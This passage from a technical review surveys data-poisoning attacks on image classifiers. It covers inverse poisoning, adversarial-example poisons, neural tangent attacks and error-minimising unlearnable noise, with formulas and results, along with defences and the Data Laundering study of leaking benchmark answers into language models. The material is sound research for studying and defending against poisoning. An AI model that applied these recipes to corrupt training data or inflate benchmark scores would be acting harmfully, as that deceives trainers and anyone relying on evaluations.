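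Zhu and colleagues explain that a teacher who already has the model may have no way to hand it over except through training data. A geologist who can classify rocks cannot copy that skill into a student's head, so she picks instructive samples to show. Similarly, somebody who wants to corrupt a spam filter usually can't install new weights in it but can send it emails. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a code in which the teacher encodes a model as a training set and the learning algorithm decodes it. In inverse poisoning, the encoded model is a set of weights fitted to the test images.

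The right code depends on the decoder. Suppose that the learner fits a line $y=\theta x$ by ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\theta^2$ to the squared error and so pulls the slope toward zero. A single example on the target line $y=\theta^* x$ then teaches too small a slope. The teacher has to compensate by raising the example to

$$y=\theta^* x+\frac{\lambda\theta^*}{x}.$$

If the target slope is 1 and the teacher assumes $\lambda=1$ when it is really 2, the teacher's example at $x=1$ leads the learner to a slope of 2/3. The method depends on knowing the learner, which is also why the matching frozen network gave Chan-Hon-Tong's poisoner such an advantage.

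Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, had already treated poisoning as teaching toward a bad model. In their attack on an SVM, the attacker starts from the original features $X_0$ and looks for altered features $X$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\|\hat w(X)-w^*\|^2+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|X-X_0\|^2.$$

Here $\hat w(X)$ stands for the weights that training produces from the altered data, $w^*$ for the target weights and $\mu$ for the importance of keeping the changes small. The attacker computes how the trained weights respond to a change in the data, uses this to change the data slightly, retrains and repeats. The same procedure can improve the model if $w^*$ is a good set of weights.

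One of their experiments used 1,600 wines, each with 11 measurements and a label for good or poor quality. The attacker wanted the SVM to rely only on alcohol content. To get target weights, Mei and Zhu relabelled the wines by alcohol content alone and trained a second SVM on these labels. They compared their attack with a "naive" one that changes each wine's measurements separately, and as little as possible, so that the target weights classify it correctly with a full margin.

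The naive attack is close to the return favor algorithm, which also improves each example separately under the desired weights without simulating training. The naive attack also reached the target, but its effort, which is proportional to the total squared change, was about 40% higher than that of the optimised attack (515 compared with 370). This was an easy case because the model was linear and trained directly on the features that the attacker could alter, and the changes did not have to be invisible.

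*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduces a later method that also serves both purposes, but for deep learning. It modifies training so that the final result responds smoothly to changes in the data, then adjusts the data along the gradient of that result. When used to select training data on the DataComp-small benchmark, it beat the previous best method by about as much as that method had beaten random selection. It can also poison data to lower accuracy. To raise accuracy, it selects existing examples without changing their pixels, so it is related to inverse poisoning but differs from it.

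Chan-Hon-Tong appears to be the only author who uses the term "inverse poisoning" in this sense. Two papers with similar titles have aims other than raising test accuracy. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* concerns attackers who tamper with gradients during training, and how much of the same harm an attacker can do through data alone. *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (2024) uses harmful poisoning as a defence against people who try to reconstruct private data from a model's outputs.

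### Could it cancel a poison?

If the same procedure can raise accuracy as well as lower it, a defender might hope to use it to undo a poisoning attack. For linear models it can cancel the attack exactly, but another of Mei and Zhu's experiments shows why this is less useful than it seems.

They took the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted by least squares falls by 0.1 days per year, which indicates warming. Their fictitious attacker wants to hide the trend by altering the yearly counts $y$. The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the counts, $\hat\beta=a\cdot y$, with weights $a$ that depend only on the years. The smallest change, in total squared size, that makes the line flat is

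$$\delta=-\frac{\hat\beta}{\|a\|^2}\,a,$$

since $a\cdot(y+\delta)=\hat\beta-\hat\beta=0$. It adjusts almost every year a little.

A defender who subtracts $\delta$ recovers the original slope exactly. The defender can easily compute $a$ from the years, but the size of the correction also depends on the true slope $\hat\beta$, which the defender is trying to find. Only someone who already knows the slope, and so has no need to repair the data, can compute the correction.

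The averaging learner has the same problem. A poison that adds $e\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(v)$ to a share $p$ of the images moves the weights by $p\,e\,\mathrm{sign}(v)$. The defender can undo this by adding $-p\,e\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(v)$ to every image, without finding out which ones the poisoner altered. But the defender must know $v$, either from the poisoner's recipe or by comparing the poisoned weights with trustworthy ones, and a defender who has trustworthy weights can use them as the model. With a deep network, the cancellation also would not be exact, because the effects of two perturbations do not just add up.

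Mei and Zhu suggested working out which parts of the data an optimal attack would change and having analysts inspect them, rather than using counter-poison. For instance, when they penalised the total absolute change in the lake example instead of the squared change, the best attack altered only the last year, by a large amount.

The objection is weaker when the defender has some trustworthy data but too little to train on. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, start from a few examples whose labels an expert has checked. Their method looks for the smallest set of label changes in the training data that makes the trained model agree with the checked examples. An expert then inspects the changed labels.

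In one test, Zhang, Zhu and Wright took 100 training points along a sine curve and altered 24 of them to turn one peak upside down. They supplied three trusted points, all near one side of that peak. The method flagged wrong points throughout the peak, while two simpler methods found only those close to the trusted points. In another test, they used 400 images of handwritten digits, 133 of them with wrong labels, and 160 trusted images. The method restored more than half of the wrong labels in fewer than 200 suggestions. These results don't include the accuracy of a retrained model, so they don't show how much the defender gains over training on the trusted images alone.

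The strongest case for a counter-technique is roughly that the training set, even when partly wrong, supplies most of the information, and the trusted examples show where to correct it. But Zhang, Zhu and Wright correct labels, while adversarial poisoning alters pixels and leaves labels unchanged. They say that their method extends easily to features, but test it only on labels and on models whose training has a single best solution. A model's prediction can also differ from a trusted label for reasons other than bad training data, such as the model being too simple for the task. Later defenders have used small clean validation sets to compute helpful noise for images. As with label correction, this raises the question of how much one would gain by simply training on the clean set.

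### Who could gain from it

Inverse poisoning makes sense for somebody who can edit the training data and has information that the trainer lacks, but does not control the training, such as a dataset publisher. The publisher may hold extra labelled images that it cannot release because of a licence or the privacy of the people in them. Perturbing the other images could then pass on part of what networks would have learned from the extra ones. The publisher would have to choose the perturbations without knowing which networks people will train. Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher cannot, in general, teach several different learners perfectly with a single training set, even if the teacher knows exactly how each of them learns.

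Cheating on a benchmark is simpler, because the cheat wants information about the test set to leak into the training data. Suppose a contest asks for improved training data and the organisers train the model themselves. A contestant who has obtained the test labels could alter the training images by a few brightness levels to raise test accuracy. The organisers would find no test images or wrong labels in the submission. They could detect the changes by comparing the submission with the original files, and could measure how much of the gain was real by testing the model on newly collected images.

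Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, did something very similar with language models. They first trained a teacher model on the questions and answers of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. They then trained a student model on a separate collection of medical questions, partly on the correct answers and partly to imitate the scores that the teacher gave to each option. With $\alpha$ as the weight of the imitation, the student's loss was

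$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{correct answers}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{imitation}}.$$

The student never trained on a GPQA question, but a two-layer version of BERT, an early language model, still scored 74% on GPQA, close to the 77% of OpenAI's o1, the best model in the comparison. When the same model trained on ordinary medical or reading-comprehension questions without the teacher, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing. With the teacher, it reached 48.5% even at $\alpha=0.1$. The effect varied widely between models, and students from the newer LLaMA family scored only 30% to 39%. Mansurov and colleagues list no clean scores for those students, so it is unclear how much of their scores came from leakage.

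Data laundering passes on information about the test set through the teacher's scores, so the trainer has to agree to imitate a teacher, while inverse poisoning hides it in the images and the trainer can use the ordinary labels. Data laundering can also happen by accident. A researcher who trains a small model to imitate a larger one often doesn't know what the larger one trained on, and if that included the benchmark, the small model's score will be too high.

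## Adversarial examples used as training data

In 2021 Fowl and colleagues turned the training images into ordinary adversarial examples and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these images did worse than random guessing. This attack did much more damage than the return favor algorithm, and it didn't use the test set.

### The method

The poisoner trains a surrogate on the clean training images and freezes its weights $\theta^*$. For each image, the poisoner then looks for the perturbation that raises the surrogate's loss the most:

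$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big).$$

The search takes 250 small steps along the gradient. After each step, it clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon=8/255$ of the original. The perturbed image keeps its correct label. This method therefore makes images harder for a good model, unlike the return favor algorithm, which makes them easier for a bad one.

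In the class-targeted version, the poisoner picks a wrong class $g(y)$ for each class $y$ and pushes every image of class $y$ toward it:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big).$$

No two classes share a target. For CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues gave each class the target three places along the list of classes, so they pushed images of cats toward "frog" and images of frogs toward "truck".

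Neither formula includes the trainer's model, so the poison could easily have failed on networks other than the surrogate. This was tested by poisoning all of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 surrogate and training five kinds of network on it from scratch. The table gives the networks' clean accuracy.

| Trainer's network | Unaltered data | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Class-targeted, 8/255 |
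|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 6.25% | 7.25% |
| VGG19 | 92.24% | 52.97% | 10.98% | 7.03% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.68% | 41.06% | 7.03% | 7.08% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.90% | 42.91% | 7.16% | 6.22% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.31% | 33.99% | 6.11% | 7.15% |

Random noise of the same maximum size left ResNet-18 at 90.52% accuracy, so the damage depends on the direction of the changes and not only on their size. The choice of surrogate mattered less. Even with VGG19, the weakest of the five surrogates tested, the trained networks reached only 18% to 24% accuracy.

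The strength of an untargeted poison depends on the random starting point of the search. Fowl and colleagues say they report one of their better poisoned data sets, so the untargeted figures somewhat overstate the typical strength. They consider this choice reasonable because a data owner can make several versions and release the strongest. Class targeting gave more stable results.

Class targeting also made a large difference on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The untargeted poison lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while the class-targeted one lowered it to 1.45%, or to 3.57% at half the perturbation size. The paper's hypothesis, which fits these results, is that untargeted perturbations push images from many classes into the same few wrong ones. Training would then ignore the added features because they occur under too many labels to help tell them apart. Class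 targeting would instead give each label its own wrong feature.

They also tried class targeting on face recognition, where the poisoner could alter only the photographs of 50 people in a training set of more than 10,000. The model's accuracy on those 50 people fell from 86% to 8%.

### When the trainer also has clean images

A company that scrapes photographs will probably collect some unaltered ones, so Fowl and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of clean and poisoned images and compared them with networks trained on the clean images alone.

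| Clean share of the data | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, with poisoned rest | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, with poisoned rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

With 80% clean data, adding the poisoned images lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point, so the trainer would have done just as well to discard them. A saboteur achieves little by altering 10,000 images this way, since accuracy ends up less than one point below the 94.56% the model would have reached on fully clean data. A data owner has more reason to be satisfied, because the trainer gains almost nothing from the owner's images.

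The poisoned images were still of some use for training. When only a tenth of the data was clean, adding the poisoned nine tenths raised accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet.

### What the network learns from poisoned images

ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, so the poison does not prevent training, which was the aim of some earlier attacks. The clean originals of those images are adversarial examples for the trained network, which classified only 6.16% of them correctly, although no pixel value differs by more than 8 levels between the clean and poisoned versions.

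This leaves two explanations. Adversarial examples may be so unlike natural images that nothing learned from them carries over, or they may contain features that do carry over but belong to the wrong class. In the second case, an image of a dog perturbed toward "cat" contains faint patterns that networks use to recognise cats. Because the image is still labelled "dog", the network learns to associate these patterns with dogs. It then classifies clean photographs of cats, which contain the same patterns, as dogs. This would also explain accuracy below 10%, since a network that had learned nothing would be right one time in ten.

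The errors fit the second explanation. Networks trained on class-targeted poison confused the same classes the poisoner had paired, even though the poisoner computed the perturbations on a different network.

Fowl and colleagues then gave each poisoned image the label that the surrogate assigned to it, a method Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2019. If the surrogate classified a perturbed dog as a cat, the new label was "cat". Most of these labels look wrong to a person. Yet ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when the labels were the surrogate's probabilities for all ten classes, and to 78.98% when they were only its most probable class.

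This test used the untargeted poison, so two images of dogs can end up in different wrong classes, and the new labels have to match something in the individual images. If the test had used class targeting, relabelling would only have renamed the network's outputs, and the result would have followed from the error pattern already described.

The surrogate's labels might also help by themselves, because they contain information about its decision boundaries. To measure this, the researchers had the CIFAR-10 surrogate label photographs of house numbers and trained a ResNet-18 on the photographs with those labels. The ResNet-18 reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above chance but far below the accuracy from training on relabelled poison. Most of the recovery therefore comes from the perturbed images.

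One test used relabelled class-targeted poison but left out every image that had started as a photograph of a cat. Under the class swap, the remaining images labelled "cat" were perturbed aeroplanes, but the trained network could still classify clean photographs of cats. It failed on frogs, because the deleted cat images were the ones with added frog features. It tended to call frogs trucks, the label given to the perturbed frog photographs, so it had also learned something from the frogs visible in them.

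The poison's effect also depends on which features the surrogate relies on. When Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data still reached 81.79% accuracy. Such a surrogate relies less on features that a small perturbation can change, so the perturbations computed from it contain fewer of those features.

These tests are strong evidence that networks classify images partly by patterns that people do not notice, and that these patterns are informative about the class. Otherwise a network could not have learned to recognise real cats from altered aeroplanes. Many architectures use the same patterns, which explains why the poison transfers. A person checking the labels finds nothing wrong because they match the visible objects, but the network learns from the unnoticed patterns, for which most of the labels are wrong.

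### Why the 2018 control showed almost no loss

In 2018, Chan-Hon-Tong ran a control that looks like the same attack, with perturbations computed from fairly trained weights. It did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reduced it by only 2 points on CIFAR-100. The two experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | 2018 control | 2021 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel | 1 level | 8 levels |
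| Gradient steps | apparently 1 | 250 |
| Layers that the trainer trains | last layer only | all |
| Trainer's starting weights | pretrained on ImageNet | random |

The averaging learner from the earlier sections shows why size could matter so much. If the poisoner perturbs every image against the learner's own clean weights $w$, each weight moves toward zero and possibly past it:

$$w_j' = w_j - e\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j).$$

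Suppose again that every weight is five levels in size. A change of one level reduces each weight to four, which shortens $w$ but alters no predictions, while a change of eight levels leaves minus three and reverses every prediction. Real images are less uniform, so accuracy should fall more gradually. Fowl and colleagues found that accuracy still fell steeply as the changes grew, with ResNet-18 keeping 40.14% accuracy at 4 levels and 6.25% at 8. They did not test a change of one level.

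They tested the number of steps more thoroughly. At 8 levels, ResNet-18's accuracy was 16.53% after a search of 50 steps and 9.87% after 100. With the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, it was 76.35%. One step at full size therefore lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with 88 for the full search. A single step of one level should lower it even less.

How much the extent of training matters is less certain, because the closest tests used other poisons. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise, a poison that lowers the training loss instead of raising it. A network that started from random weights reached 16.42% accuracy, and one that started from ImageNet weights reached 61.82%. When they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, accuracy fell steadily. Lu and colleagues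 measured small drops in accuracy when they used the same kind of noise on frozen features, which also suggests that the poison does less harm when the network learns less from the poisoned data.

The one relevant result for the 2021 attack itself is in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026), where a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 76.56% accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 images poisoned this way. The paper gives no figure for clean data, but Li and colleagues got 86.48% from a pretrained ResNet-50 in a similar test. Pretraining therefore seems to remove most of the damage. Nobody appears to have tested the attack on a network with frozen features, as in the 2018 control.

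None of these differences fully explains the gap between the main 2018 poison and the control, because one pass of the poison had the same limits as the control and still lowered accuracy by 12 and 13 points. Chan-Hon-Tong attributes the gap to knowledge of the test set, which was not used to make the control.

The sign error in the 2018 pseudo-code suggests another possibility, that the two studies do not conflict. Chan-Hon-Tong describes the control as the same algorithm with fair weights in place of the desired ones. If the program had the minus sign that fits the main results, it made the control images *easier* for a fair model to classify, which is the opposite of what Fowl and colleagues did. In the averaging learner, five levels would become six, and no prediction would change.

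If the program instead had the plus sign and un-negated test weights, the control images would have been adversarial examples, and their small effect would have to come from the size of the perturbations, the single step and the frozen features. Both readings are conjecture. Running the control with each sign would show which is correct, and then repeating it with larger perturbations would show how much size contributes.

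Larger perturbations do not make the return favor algorithm much stronger on modern networks. In *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Yuan and Wu (2021) ran it with 10 steps and a limit of 8 levels, using bad weights for an entire surrogate network instead of just the last layer. When they trained whole networks on the result, accuracy fell from 91.92% to 88.76% for ResNet-18 and from 92.71% to 88.81% for DenseNet-121. This suggests that a small perturbation was not the only weakness of the 2018 method, although it does not test the 2018 control.

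### Neural tangent generalization attacks

Yuan and Wu used the return favor algorithm as a baseline for their own attack. Unlike Fowl and colleagues, they kept the trainer in the two-level problem, but replaced the real network with an idealised one whose training they could write as a formula.

The formula comes from a theory of very wide neural networks. As the layers of a network grow wider, its training by gradient descent becomes more and more predictable, and in the limit it depends only on a fixed measure of similarity between pairs of images, the neural tangent kernel. Let $K_{tt}$ hold the similarities between all pairs of training images, and $K_{vt}$ those between validation images and training images. If $Y_t$ holds the training labels, the average prediction on the validation images after training for a time $s$ is

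$$\bar f_s = K_{vt}\,K_{tt}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K_{tt}s}\big)\,Y_t ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. At $s=0$ the prediction is zero. As $s$ grows, the term in brackets approaches $I$ and the idealised network fits the training labels ever more closely.

Perturbing the training images changes the similarities, which determine the predictions. The poisoner can therefore compute how each pixel affects the validation loss without any training, and change the pixels to raise that loss. The validation images can come from the owner's data. Yuan and Wu set aside 15% of the training set for this.

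Changing each pixel by at most 8 levels, the attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.92% to 33.29%, and DenseNet-121's from 92.71% to 37.79%. The poisoner has to choose $s$, the moment in training at which the poison should work best, and the ResNet-18 result used an early one, $s=8$. Poison designed for endless training left the same network at 81.45%, because real training stops long before that. Choosing an early moment also produces coarser patterns in the images, which is consistent with earlier findings that networks learn coarse patterns first.

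Yuan and Wu also measured how much the poisoning depends on computing the perturbations jointly. They divided the training set into blocks and computed the perturbations for each block independently. ResNet-18 kept 89.78% accuracy with blocks of one image, 80.34% with blocks of 100, 49.61% with blocks of 1,000, and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000.

The attack by Fowl and colleagues does more damage than the neural tangent attack, even though it perturbs each image separately. Its perturbations are still coordinated, because they all use features that the surrogate model learned from the whole data set. In the neural tangent attack, this coordination comes from using a large block.

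### Comparisons since then

Later results conflict on which of the two attacks is stronger. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a 2021 study in which the adversarial examples did more damage and a 2022 study in which the neural tangent attack did. In their own test with a pretrained ResNet-50, the neural tangent attack was clearly better, at 55.32% against 76.56% for the adversarial examples. They caution that such rankings depend heavily on the data set and the network.

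Hapuarachchi and Xiong also compared the two attacks by fitting a simple linear classifier to the images of each poisoned data set. The classifier could fit 48.04% of the labels of clean CIFAR-10 images, 76.12% with the adversarial examples and 99.79% with the neural tangent attack. The neural tangent perturbations evidently contain patterns simple enough for a linear model to match with the labels. A poison does not seem to need such patterns to survive pretraining, since another one in the same comparison left the linear fit at 48.75% and still limited the pretrained network to 57.95% accuracy.

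Hapuarachchi and Xiong report from earlier work that neither attack protects data against contrastive learning. In this method, a network learns without labels to give two altered versions of the same picture similar features, and the trainer adds labels only afterwards. The relabelling experiments suggest that adversarial examples fail here because the images contain useful features, and the harm comes from pairing them with the wrong labels.

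Researchers now hold these attacks to a higher standard than in 2021. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) calls it crucial to show that a poison works under ordinary supervised training, self-supervised training (including contrastive learning) and adversarial training, because a data owner cannot know how somebody will train on the images. Fowl and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training restores much of the lost accuracy.

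Poisons designed for pretrained networks can still work on them. Li and colleagues also push images toward wrong classes, but they start from a pretrained surrogate and keep updating it while they compute the perturbations. They make one perturbation per class, strong enough to pull images of other classes toward that class, and add it to images that already belong to the class. The network can therefore rely on the perturbation and ignore the object in the picture. They begin with the wrong classes that the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one, then use random ones, and finish with the least similar. The accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.10% with clean images to 23.68% after the first stage and 14.40% after all three.

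## Perturbations that teach a network a shortcut

A poisoner can also ruin a network by making every training image easier to classify, the opposite of turning it into an adversarial example. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) called such perturbations error-minimising noise and the perturbed images unlearnable examples. A ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise reached 19.93% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.77% for one trained on unaltered images.

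### Noise that lowers the training loss

The poisoner again uses a surrogate, but this one keeps learning from the perturbed images. With $\theta$ for the surrogate's weights, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Both minimisations lower the same loss. Fowl and colleagues instead froze a trained surrogate and raised its loss.

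Huang and colleagues solve their problem by alternating between the weights and the noise.

1. Start with an untrained surrogate.
2. Train it for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
3. Hold its weights still and move each image a few small steps against the gradient, $x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, staying within 8 levels of the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the surrogate makes almost no errors on the perturbed images.

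The surrogate must train only briefly between noise updates. Early on, it has learned few features of ships or frogs, so the noise update strengthens whatever pattern happens to lower the loss. The next training steps make the surrogate rely more on that pattern, and the next update strengthens it again.

The poisoner can compute separate noise for each image or one pattern for each class. Huang and colleagues tested both with ResNet-18. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the ImageNet figures are for 100 of its classes.

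| Data set | Clean accuracy, separate noise per image | Clean accuracy, one pattern per class |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet subset | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

Using one pattern per class takes less computation than using one per image and usually does more damage, but a trainer who obtains a single original photograph can work out the pattern and remove it from the whole class. Even a random pattern for each class eventually ruins the network, though the trainer can avoid the damage by stopping after about 15 passes through the data.

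Huang and colleagues also tried adversarial examples and concluded that they do not prevent learning. Fowl and colleagues later succeeded with them, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* attributes this to their search of 250 steps, compared with the 20 that Huang and colleagues used.

### Why an easier training set ruins clean accuracy

Suppose each image consists of two numbers and has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The first number, $x_1=y$, is a weak but perfectly reliable feature of the object. The second, $x_2$, measures how much of a faint pattern the image contains. In natural images, it is independent of the label and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The poisoner adds five units of the pattern to positive images and subtracts five from negative ones, so $x_2=5y+z$, where $z$ is the natural variation.

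A perturbation can be invisible and still be large compared with the natural variation between images in the same direction. Adding a pattern that changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by 8 levels moves the image $8\sqrt{3072}\approx 443$ levels in the pattern's direction. If pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 60 levels, the natural content also has a standard deviation of only 60 levels in that direction.

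The trainer starts with both weights at zero and lowers the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)})$. One gradient step of size 1 moves each weight by half the average of label times input, which gives $w_1=0.5$ and $w_2=2.5$. A typical training image now has a score of

$$0.5\cdot 1+2.5\cdot 5=13$$

in favour of its correct label, so the model gives that label a probability of 99.9998%. Only 0.5 of the 13 comes from the real feature. Each further update is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to wrong labels, so the next change to $w_1$ is about ten thousand times smaller than the first. Learning has practically stopped.

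A clean test image lacks the added pattern, so its score in favour of the correct label is $0.5+2.5\,yz$, which is positive only 58% of the time. A model trained on unaltered images would have given $x_2$ no weight and classified every test image correctly. The real feature still helps the poisoned model a little, but the large weight on $x_2$ turns harmless variation into errors. A deep network must also build its real features layer by layer, and the gradient for doing so disappears once the loss is near zero.

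Error-minimising noise and inverse poisoning both change an image to lower its loss, but under different weights. In inverse poisoning, the weights come from the test images, so the perturbations strengthen features that work on the test set and lower the test loss. In the example, the poisoner would enlarge $x_1$. Huang and colleagues' surrogate learns only from the perturbed training images, so the noise strengthens anything that separates those images, whether or not it occurs elsewhere. Their formula minimises only the training loss, and the test loss rises as a side effect.

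Clean images in the training set restore most of the accuracy, since a model cannot classify them by a pattern they lack. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 images carried separate noise, ResNet-18 reached 86.85%, slightly more than the 84.30% it reached when trained on the clean fifth alone. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* derives this from the observation that the gradients for clean and perturbed images are nearly perpendicular. If a share $p$ of the data is perturbed, one small training step then changes the loss $L_c$ on the clean images by

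$$-\eta\,(1-p)\,\|\nabla_\theta L_c\|^2.$$

The perturbed images slow down learning from the clean ones but don't work against it.

The noise can still protect a class or a person whose pictures all carry it. When Huang and colleagues perturbed only the birds in CIFAR-10, the network misclassified nearly all clean birds and recognised the other classes as usual. In a face-recognition test, they perturbed the photographs of 50 people among more than 10,000, using noise computed with the help of 100 other people's pictures. The model recognised those 50 people in 16% of their clean photographs and everyone else in 86%. It could still judge fairly well whether two photographs of people in the group of 50 showed the same person, because it had learned to compare faces from everyone else's photographs.

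### Evidence that networks learn the noise

If the noise works as a shortcut, it should be easy to learn on its own. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021), Yu, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the original images from the poisoned ones, gave each remaining perturbation the label of its image, and fitted a linear model. The model fitted 100% of the labels for error-minimising noise, the neural tangent attack and class-targeted adversarial examples, and 91.5% for untargeted adversarial examples, compared with 49.9% for clean CIFAR-10 images. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes using this difference to detect poisoned data sets.

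Yu and colleagues then made noise designed only to be linearly separable. They drew random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, one corner per class, and enlarged each coordinate into a square patch of pixels. Generating this noise for CIFAR-10 takes under three seconds and needs neither a surrogate model nor the images, yet it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54%. Without the patches, the usual random cropping and flipping of training images destroys the effect.

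This proves that a simple pattern is enough to ruin a network, but not that other poisons work the same way. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tests this more directly. It adds perturbations from random training images to clean test images and counts how often the poisoned network predicts the perturbation's label instead of the object's. The network did so 88.49% of the time for the neural tangent attack, but only 17.97% of the time for a variant of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training. That variant evidently does not work simply by giving the network a pattern it can recognise on any picture.

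A shortcut can be confined to a single pixel, as in the one-pixel shortcut, which drops the usual limit on how much a pixel may change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a clean accuracy of 25.32% after training on images altered this way, in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*.

The shortcut does not have to be linear. In autoregressive noise, each pixel's perturbation is computed from those of its neighbours by a rule that differs between classes. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) found that a linear model fits only 39.58% of the labels from this noise, compared with 53.88% from clean images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless measured a clean accuracy of 11.68% for a network trained with it. In the test with exchanged perturbations, the network followed the autoregressive noise 99.52% of the time. Convolutional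 layers detect the same local relationships everywhere in an image, so they can easily learn a rule about neighbouring pixels that a linear model cannot use. The evidence therefore supports shortcuts in general, but the pattern has to be simple for the network being trained, not necessarily for a linear model.

The method proposed in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* uses a linear classifier $f$ as its only surrogate. The poisoner trains $f$ on the clean images, freezes it and chooses each perturbation to minimise

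$$0.9\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+0.1\,L_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\text{uniform}\big),$$

then releases $x-\delta$. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the perturbation alone reveals the label. The second is low when $f$ can no longer tell what the released image shows. On CIFAR-10, computing the noise took 41 seconds, compared with 1,650 for error-minimising noise, and ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77%. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 72.70% to 2.11%.

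The poisoner subtracts a pattern that $f$ associates with the correct class, so the released image is also an adversarial example against $f$. If a network learns to recognise ships by a reversed ship pattern, it may treat the normal pattern in a clean photograph as evidence against "ship". Part of the damage may therefore come from real features paired with the wrong labels, as it does with the adversarial examples of Fowl and colleagues.

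The paper also proposes that all such poisons work by making networks behave more like linear models. It measures linearity by how much accuracy a network loses on one-step adversarial examples. All eight poisons tested increased this drop when half the training data was perturbed. But a network can also become more vulnerable by relying on faint patterns, without becoming more linear, so this result does not establish the proposed explanation.

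### The mutual-information account

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, reject linear shortcuts as a full explanation. They cite the autoregressive noise, and the fact that after training on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, linear classifiers still reach over 30% clean accuracy while deep networks fall to about 10%. If the damage came only from a linear pattern, linear classifiers should be harmed at least as much.

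This second objection is weaker than it looks, because the linear model in the two-number example also keeps some useful weight on the real feature, and it has no deeper features to fail to build. Zhu, Miao and colleagues also report that adversarial examples are about as hard to separate linearly as clean data, whereas Yu and colleagues separated the perturbations almost perfectly. The two results may differ because a linear model can separate the perturbations alone more easily than the perturbed images.

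Their own explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. If $Z$ stands for a network's features for a clean image and $Z'$ for its features for the poisoned version, then

$$I(Z,Z')=H(Z')-H(Z'\mid Z),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They argue that effective poisons lower this quantity. They estimated it for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by projecting the features onto single lines and counting how the values fall together.

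| Training data | Clean accuracy | Estimated mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.45% | 0.712 |
| Random noise | 94.11% | 0.675 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 0.640 |
| Neural tangent attack | 23.11% | 0.613 |
| Adversarial examples | 11.21% | 0.587 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41% | 0.562 |
| Zhu, Miao and colleagues' method | 9.95% | 0.497 |

Across all the poisons tested, the rank correlation between the drop in accuracy and the drop in mutual information was 0.78, and three other estimators of mutual information gave a similar trend. The sizes of the two drops match less well. Random noise lowers mutual information by 0.037 and accuracy by a third of a percentage point. Replacing random noise with error-minimising noise lowers mutual information by about another 0.037, but accuracy by 70 points.

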